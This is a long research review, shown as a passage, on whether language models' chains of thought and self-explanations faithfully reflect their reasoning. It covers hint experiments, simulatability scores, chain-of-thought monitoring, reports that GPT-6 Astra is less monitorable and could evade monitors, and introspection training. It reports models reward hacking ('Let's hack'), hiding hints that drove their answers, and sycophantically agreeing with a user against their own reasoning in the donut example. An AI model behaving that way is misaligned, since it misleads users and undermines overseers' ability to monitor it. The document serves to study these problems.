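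The results probably differ because the methods measured different things. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A chain can mention the professor's opinion, go through some chemistry and then present the chemistry as the reason. A doctor reading a similar chain from the reflux model would learn that the patient suspected reflux, but not that the suggestion had changed the diagnosis.

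Users may see even less, because the final answer often omits what the chain contains. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of Young's chains acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies the same gap and repeats the overall figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical experiment is better support, since its final responses also left out misleading sentences more often than the chains did. The keyword count can't show whether a model left out the hint to conceal it or just to keep the answer short.

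### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. In their view, a faithful chain must contain correct reasoning, affect the answer and include all the relevant causes, but it doesn't have to describe every computation. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret models. Among the medical papers, 16 out of 42 did so.

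Their main reason for doubt is that a language model computes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought gives one step at a time. In one study they cite, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with memorised patterns, such as the result of adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked for its method, it described only the carrying of digits taught in school. Chains of thought can also contain errors that the model corrects without saying so. A model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step, so the written steps can't be how it got 13.

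Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happened in the network. A chain that doesn't mention the hint may still describe other steps the model took, and it may help an observer predict the model's answers.

The researchers tested three small models with three types of hint. Under the usual experiment, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful in every case. The researchers then ran other tests on those chains. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60%. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and asked for its answer again without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer for at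 least half of the chains. These chains had some connection to the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

The researchers also asked for many chains per question, to see whether a model that omits the hint once will mention it another time. If *n* chains lead to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is

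1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With 16 chains and the professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose for hints in the form of a metadata tag or black squares next to the suggested option.

Zaman and Srivastava take the measure's rise with *k* for the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness. But the measure rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A user normally sees only one chain, which would not mention the hint in 87% of cases.

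The most interesting result of the hint experiments is that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. Suppose the patient's remark leads the reflux model to write at length about burning and to dismiss the pain on the stairs. If the researcher deletes the remark but keeps this chain, and the model still answers reflux, then the chain is part of the cause of the diagnosis. It would still mislead the doctor, who could not tell that the model focused on the burning because of the remark.

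Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of a chain false. However, the hint experiment counts only cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option. Except when the answer switched by chance, the hint caused the switch, so a chain that omits it is at best partly faithful. Someone who wants to know whether the patient's suggestion affected the diagnosis can't assume it had no effect just because the chain doesn't mention it.

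### When a model needs its chain of thought

A chain of thought can be useful even when it is an incomplete explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, propose using it to detect dangerous behaviour. An automated monitor reads the chain and flags suspicious passages so that another system or a person can block or examine the action. Models that exploit flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which makes the behaviour easier to detect than it would be from their actions alone.

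Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's tendency to write down its reasoning and its need to do so. The need comes from the structure of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. While a Transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The token it writes then goes back into the first layer, where the calculation can continue. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

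Lanham and colleagues found that the model depended on its chain of thought for algebra but rarely for school science. A model needs no written steps to copy an option from the prompt, so hint experiments mostly measure its tendency to mention an influence. They are poor evidence about long tasks that the model can't complete without writing out steps.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a similar argument. Experiments by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggested that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, not as a report to the reader.

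Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text, and it may leave out important considerations. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe monitoring the chain of thought as an extra layer of safety and warn that a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

The two position papers, both co-authored by Yoshua Bengio, disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication but to check them with other methods before relying on them as explanations. Korbak and colleagues agree that chains are incomplete. A monitor can still be useful if it catches some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a doctor who asks about a particular diagnosis needs the reason for that diagnosis.

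### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is the degree to which a chain of thought lets a monitor detect what it is looking for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, measures it by the extent to which the chain contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A chain that includes this information can be monitorable even if it is not a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less resource-intensive method, in which a language model scores a chain's legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains).

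Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could decline. Larger-scale reinforcement learning could make chains less readable, and training that directly rewards or penalises their content could make them less faithful. New types of network could also do more of their reasoning in activations rather than in text. The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

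Li cites an earlier OpenAI paper which suggested that larger models with longer chains of thought were more monitorable. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, Astra, was less monitorable than earlier models. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "a substantial decrease". Monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

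OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. OpenAI thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues' argument would predict. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though these results all come from OpenAI's tests of its own model. Breaking fewer rules makes a model safer in that respect, but lower monitorability makes the remaining violations harder to detect.

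Astra's design has also alarmed several safety experts. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses the model's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before writing a token. The experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Their concern did not depend on looping making Astra itself harder to monitor.

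Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research, and it released Astra with additional monitoring of the chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the paper, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

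## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

A hint experiment can test an explanation only if the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that this is becoming rarer because the strongest models now ignore most hints, and they report that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models still follow hints, including the 12 that Young tested. Even when a model follows the hint, the experiment tests for only one influence, which the researcher chose in advance.

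A more general test is to use the explanation to predict the model's other answers. If the explanation gives the criterion the model used, readers should be able to predict the model's answers to related inputs better with the explanation than without it. For the reflux model, a reader could predict the diagnosis for a second patient who has the same symptoms but suggests a different illness, then run the model to check.

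### Counterfactual simulatability

Hase and Bansal had students predict a model's behaviour from its explanations in 2020. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose, and called it counterfactual simulatability. In their simplest example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

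A model's explanation can be factually accurate and still mislead readers about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. But when researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no.

For each explanation, a language model wrote six or ten related questions. People then read the explanation and decided what answer it implied for each question, if any. The researchers calculated two scores from the questions that had an implied answer:

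- Precision is the share of these questions on which the model gave the implied answer.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between two of these questions. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written after it. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise. To check the method, the researchers made a model write an explanation for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

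People often disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, some readers thought an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others did not. GPT-4 agreed with the readers about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a low standard, but it made language models reasonable to try as a cheaper alternative to human readers.

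The main weakness of precision is that it doesn't measure what the explanation added. A reader who predicts the model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time with an explanation might have done as well without it.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, deals with this by having a second language model, the predictor, make each prediction twice. Both times it sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question. The explanation appears only in one of the two prompts. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is its accuracy with it, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

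NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

NSG is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% of the time with them. The explanations added 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 6/30, or 20%. Going from 90% to 92% would also give 20%. An NSG of 100% means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they lowered accuracy. The score becomes unreliable when accuracy without explanations (*A*₀) is close to 100%, because going from 98% to 99% counts as 50%.

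### The experiment on 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets were tables about real or invented people, and a program turned these tables into short descriptions. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

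For the six tables, the related question was another row that differed from the original in at most two features. Changing only one feature can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together, and automatic edits can create impossible combinations, such as an earlier method's breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Staying close to the original also keeps the related question within what the explanation covers. For example, if a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1, a reader still can't tell whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

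Five language models made the predictions, and the researchers averaged their results. The table shows six of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
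| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model. The smallest models had the lowest scores, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not clearly score higher, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest score (36.5%). More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more useful than the chain of thought, perhaps because the chain was over five times as long and the predictors had trouble finding the relevant part.

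These averages combine tasks with very different scores. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). Two models also scored low, 9.4% and 2.9%, on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. A model's explanations may therefore be least informative on the subjects where people most want to check for bias.

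In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, this explanation led every predictor to expect the car to go straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved. The four men died both times, which suggests that gender affected the choice.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the models they report, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations met this definition. That probably overestimates the harm, since some of the predictors may have been wrong without the explanation too.

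The misleading explanations rarely seemed to conceal a bias. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common when the two differed in race, sex or age. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, though its explanation mentioned neither.

Some errors were unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both models, so better explanations, better use of them by the predictors, or both could raise it substantially.

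### Explanations written by a different model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by another model. To measure how much of the benefit comes from a model explaining itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Google's Gemma and Gemini models count as separate families. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

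| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, and the differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five predictors then had to predict GPT-5.2's answer to a related question about someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five were right when they had read GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when they had read Claude's.

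But such cases are unusual. Another model's explanation improved predictions 88 to 95% as much as the model's own did, so most of the predictive value doesn't come from self-knowledge. A model from another family can provide that value by giving good reasons for the same answer. Models trained on similar text may also use similar criteria.

Part of the gain may not depend on the reasons given in the explanations. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the answer would change. When the model had kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one. An explanation that simply supports the original answer could have some of this effect by making the predictor less likely to predict a change.

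Better predictors also gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%. A newer predictor might gain even less.

The remaining difference of 2 to 4 points is evidence of some self-knowledge, but its source is unclear. Most of the models could draw on their own chain of thought when explaining an answer. The Gemma models had no chain of thought, and their advantage was the smallest. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model might observe its own reasoning, or might have learned facts about its habits during training. The comparison is also a weaker test than Li's idea of privileged access requires, because nobody trained the other models to describe the model they were explaining.

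### Training a model to be predictable from its reasoning

If predictions can measure explanations, they can also provide a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model to write chains of thought that help another model, the simulator, predict its answers. The method has five steps:

1. Create pairs of inputs. Either a program adds a hint to a question and keeps the version without it, or a language model writes a related question.
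2. Run the model on both inputs and record its answers and its chain of thought for the original one.
3. Show the simulator the original question, chain and answer, and ask it to predict the other answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its own chain, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right. For hints, the rewritten chain says openly that the hint influenced the answer.
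5. Train the model to make the helpful chains more probable and the unhelpful ones less probable.

For one pair of chains, the last step reduces

−*R* log *p*(helpful chain) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(unhelpful chain))

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a chain and its answer. The weight *R* depends on whether the chain improved or worsened the simulator's prediction, compared with seeing the answer alone. A tiny constant, left out here, keeps the second logarithm finite.

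In tests with hints, the simulator has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. Its score is the square root of the product of two rates: the share of influenced answers it correctly identifies and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. A simulator that always predicted that the hint had changed the answer would get 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, so its score would be zero.

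Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points for gpt-oss-120b on four datasets. On sentence pairs like those in Camburu and colleagues' experiment, the simulator caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to hints not used in training. Simply telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, the model argued in its chain of thought that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and agreed with her anyway. This is close to the true reply in the reflux example, but the advice is no better, because Hase and Potts reward the model for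 admitting the influence, not for resisting it.

The results were much weaker for related questions without hints, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the chains themselves became more useful. On the other two, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the chain, because the model's answers had become more consistent. There was no improvement on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly tests knowledge.

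The difference probably arises because disclosing a hint is easier than explaining an answer to a question with no hint. A model can disclose a hint in one sentence, and the rewriting step gives it examples. Without a hint, it has to identify its own criterion and state it in a way that covers other cases. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. The method worked poorly even for hints that argued against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect in a fake code comment. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. Training has therefore taught models to report one kind of influence well, but not to explain their reasoning in general.

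### Sarkar's argument that self-explanation is impossible

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that no such training could succeed without a new source of information. A real explanation of the mechanism, he says, would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data that produced the answer. If the model can't consult these, its explanation can reflect them only by luck. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He thinks asking for the answer and explanation together doesn't help, because the explanation is still generated text like any other output.

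The argument holds only if the model can't access its earlier processing, which is doubtful for current models. When a Transformer writes an explanation, it can use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, including the question and answer, as well as the text itself. Those activations may contain some information about how the answer arose, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it.

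Those experiments partly support Sarkar. In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's for predicting its behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have no special connection to its answers. But the advantage was small, even though the other model certainly had no access to the process behind the answers. Sarkar would be roughly right about most of what a typical explanation contains. The hint training by Hase and Potts is stronger evidence against him. The trained model identified most of the answers that hints had influenced while keeping false alarms below 3%, which it could not have done by reporting hints without regard to their effect. But it may have learned which hints usually change its answers instead of observing their effect each time.

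Sarkar contrasts self-explanations with methods such as LIME, which measure the model from outside. But he also cites *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang et al., 2023), which reported that feature scores written by a language model performed about as well as LIME's. This is a modest result, since attribution methods often disagree with each other, but it shows that measuring the model doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

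*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested predictions by both people and language models. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, though the results cover only one subject area. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth turn attribution scores into sentences and compare them with a model's own reasons. This is fairer than comparing raw scores with a fluent paragraph, because an explanation's form can affect how well readers use it.

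### When predictions are right for the wrong reason

A predictor can guess a model's output by doing the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

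The content of the explanation often made little difference. For a classifier that identifies professions from biographies, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods produced the same average score, 71.2%.

Hiding the label names stops predictors from solving the task directly, but then an explanation can help simply by revealing that, say, "Class 0" means surgeons. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that did only this, and it beat every real concept method. Their predictors had at most 15 billion weights and did no reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

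NSG avoids part of this problem by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations, so a predictor that ignores them adds nothing to the score. But an explanation can also help by providing general knowledge about the task. For example, an explanation that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease would help a weak predictor make better predictions about any competent model. The comparison with other models' explanations is the best control for this, and it suggests that such generic help accounts for much of the gain. Reports of NSG should therefore include that comparison.

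An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model uses a patient's age to predict whether breast cancer will return, but its explanation names menopause instead. Age and menopause usually change together in real data, so someone who believed the explanation would still predict the model's output correctly for most patients. A patient in her thirties recorded as reaching menopause at 40 or later would have shown which feature the model used, but the researchers excluded such impossible cases. Testing on realistic inputs shows how well an explanation works in practice, but finding the cause sometimes requires unrealistic ones.

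NSG is also hard to interpret if training changes the model's answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's behaviour match its stated rules. The training raised the accuracy of a predictor that had not seen the rule from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for an explanation to add. Suppose a predictor's accuracy was 70% without explanations and 76% with them before training, and 78% and 81% afterwards. The predictor would be right more often in both conditions, but NSG would fall from 20% to about 14%. Developers who use NSG during training need to report both accuracies alongside it.

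### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a convincing self-explanation can be very useful for action even when its faithfulness is doubtful. They want researchers to test explanations for plausibility, faithfulness and actionability, which is how well an explanation helps different kinds of users make informed decisions. Sarkar is more sceptical but reaches a similar view. He proposes that chatbots should tell users they can't explain their own behaviour, then give arguments for and against their answer to help users think critically. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, usually needs to know how the formula works, not how the network produced it.

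Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal for research on how models work in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They define actionability as the extent to which findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the research field. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that good results in automatic tests haven't ensured actionability, since users without technical training report that they can do little with the explanations in deployed systems.

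Studies of actionability, like studies of reliance, need a control group that sees the answer without the explanation, because people can act on an explanation without making better decisions.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the decision it is used for. A doctor deciding whether to order a heart test can use a sound medical argument even if it played no part in the model's diagnosis. But a hospital deciding whether to let the reflux model read patients' own theories needs to know how those theories affect its answers. An explanation that predicted the model's answers to other patients would help with that decision, but a good medical argument for one diagnosis would not.

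## Training a language model to describe its own computations

Hase and Potts rewarded a model for writing chains of thought that helped a second model predict the first model's answers. A more direct approach is to run an experiment on a model and then train it to state the result. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025, revised February 2026), using experiments on a model's activations as well as its inputs.

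### Running the experiment, then teaching the answer

The method involves a target model, which needs explaining, and an explainer model, which writes the explanations. When a model explains itself, the two start as identical copies. For each question *q* about the target *M*, an outside procedure *T* finds the answer, for instance by deleting a hint and running the target again. Fine-tuning then adjusts the explainer to make this loss as small as possible:

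*L* = − average over *q* of log *p*( *T*(*M*, *q*) | *q* )

*p* is the probability that the explainer gives to the measured answer when it receives the question. A question adds 0.69 to the average loss if *p* is 0.5, and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. Camburu and colleagues trained their network to imitate reasons that people had written, which rewarded plausibility. This loss instead rewards agreement with an experiment, even if people find the result unconvincing. Once the explainer is trained, users can ask it new questions without anyone running the experiment.

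### Three kinds of question

One kind of question is what a feature inside the network responds to. A feature is a recurring pattern in the network's activations, which researchers extract with a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. They write the pattern as a list of numbers, *v*, and measure how strongly it is present at a word by multiplying each number in *v* by the matching number in the activation at that word and adding the results. If the total is high for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description of the feature is "city names".

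Researchers can already generate such descriptions automatically by having a language model read passages in which the feature is strong and propose a description. A second model, the simulator, uses only the description to predict how strong the feature will be at each word. Given "city names" and the text "we'll go visit NYC", it might predict 0.1 for "visit" and 0.9 for "NYC". A better description gives a higher correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Li and colleagues took their training descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection. Their explainer receives *v* itself, inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and has to write the description.

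Another kind of question is about activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, the target might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy the activations at "Rome" into the same position in the Paris sentence, and check whether the answer changes to "Italy". They replaced a block of eight or nine neighbouring layers at a time so that the answer would change in enough cases. The explainer receives the original sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted activation, and must predict whether the answer would change and what the target would then answer.

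The remaining kind of question is about what would happen if part of the input were missing, which LIME and SHAP also measure. Li and colleagues added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions and asked how the target's answer would change without it. Similarly, a doctor could ask how the reflux model's diagnosis would change without the patient's remark, and a correct explainer would answer that it would change to angina.

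### How accurate the explainers were

The target model for feature descriptions was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. GPT-4.1-mini compared the explainers' descriptions with the reference ones, and the simulator tested how well the explainers' descriptions predicted the features' activations. The table gives scores out of 100 for features not used in training.

| Source of the description | Score |
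|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 to 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 |
| Untrained method | 40.1 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description. The untrained method puts the feature in a prompt in place of a word and asks the model what the word means. Every trained explainer beat both, so the models learned more than how to look up a similar case.

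Self-explanation also needed less data. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on one measure of quality and 80% on another. Qwen3-8B reached 35% and 24%, and the nearest-neighbour method reached 55% and 56%. Needing less data could matter more in practice than the difference in final scores, because labelling features is expensive.

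For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. An exact match means the explainer correctly predicted both whether the target's answer would change and what the answer would be.

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching, exact match | Hint removal, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
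| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

In both tasks, each model explained itself better than another model did. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but removing it changed the answer in about two thirds of the test questions. This suggests that the model needs training to report the effect of a hint.

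A good score on hint removal alone has limited practical value. Anyone who can ask the explainer about a hint can usually also delete the hint and run the target again to see its effect directly. The doctor would also have to suspect the patient's remark before asking about it, because the explainer predicts the effect of one chosen change and doesn't find the cause of the diagnosis.

### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

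Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can describe itself better than another model with the same training can describe it. A model with 8 billion parameters explained its own features better than a related model almost nine times its size did.

But two models closely related to the target did just as well as the target's own copy. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had extra training in following instructions, scored 77.1. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the target, its own copy scored 43.5, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, scored 34.5.

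Similarity to the target may therefore explain much of the advantage. Li and colleagues checked whether the target's features were active at the same words in the other models. The average correlation was 94% for Llama-3-8B, 89% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 54% for Llama-3.1-70B and close to zero for Qwen3-8B. Models with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions.

The two scores for Llama-3.1-70B support the same conclusion. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so the researchers added a table of weights to convert one into the other. Llama scored 63.9 when this converter started with random weights, and 74.1 when the researchers had first trained it to match the two models' activations. Qwen3-8B also started with a random converter, so its lower score may partly reflect difficulty in reading the target's activations.

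Another objection is that the target stays frozen while its copy is trained, so the trained copy describes the model it used to be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining existing models is more useful than insisting on that standard.

They also treat similarity as a source of privileged access rather than an alternative explanation for it. Li develops this argument in her 2026 essay (it is dated 5 February 2024, but the year must be 2026, since it discusses later work and its citation entry gives February 2026). A copy represents information in the same way as the target and can reuse the target's machinery for understanding language. An outside model first has to learn to translate the target's representations, which would explain why it needs more data.

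This is a good reason to start with a copy or close relative of the target model when training an explainer. It doesn't show that a model has special access to its own computations, since a relative with similar activations can explain them equally well.

The hint results need a different explanation because the explainer receives only text. Its prompt contains the exam question but not the target's answer. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama would often answer differently. Something similar may happen with activation patching. When Li and colleagues hid the inserted activation from the Qwen explainer, the explainer still matched 59.9% of Qwen's outcomes, more than Llama did with the activation (54.1%). Most of the Qwen explainer's success therefore came from the sentence and from what it had learned about Qwen's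 answers.

Li's essay proposes a stricter test, under which a model has privileged access only if it describes itself better than a second model with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The second model could run the first, so a model that merely simulated itself would have no advantage. Llama could not run Qwen in the hint experiment. If it could have run Qwen on each question with and without the hint, it would have had Qwen's new answer and could have checked whether the answer had changed, so Qwen's 83.4% would not have been an advantage.

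*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models on the same data to predict them. They trained pairs of models, including Llama 70B and GPT-4o, to predict each other, so that a difference in general ability could not explain the result. Every model predicted itself more accurately than the other models predicted it (*p* < 0.01). This is evidence that a model can use information about itself that isn't in its training examples, but that information may just be its own answer to the question.

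### Introspective coupling

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, dealt with the frozen target by testing the explainer against its own behaviour after training. They used three tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the main model:

- Exam questions with a hint, as in the earlier experiment.
- Stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An instruction tells the model to treat the story as the user's own or as someone else's, which can make its judgement more or less flattering.
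- Harmful and harmless requests from a user with a stated role, such as a fiction writer, which can affect whether the model refuses.

In each task, the model has to say whether its response would change without the hint, instruction or role, and what the new response would be. The researchers created the labels from the original model's behaviour and never updated them. They then trained the model to reduce

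explanation error + *λ* × behaviour change

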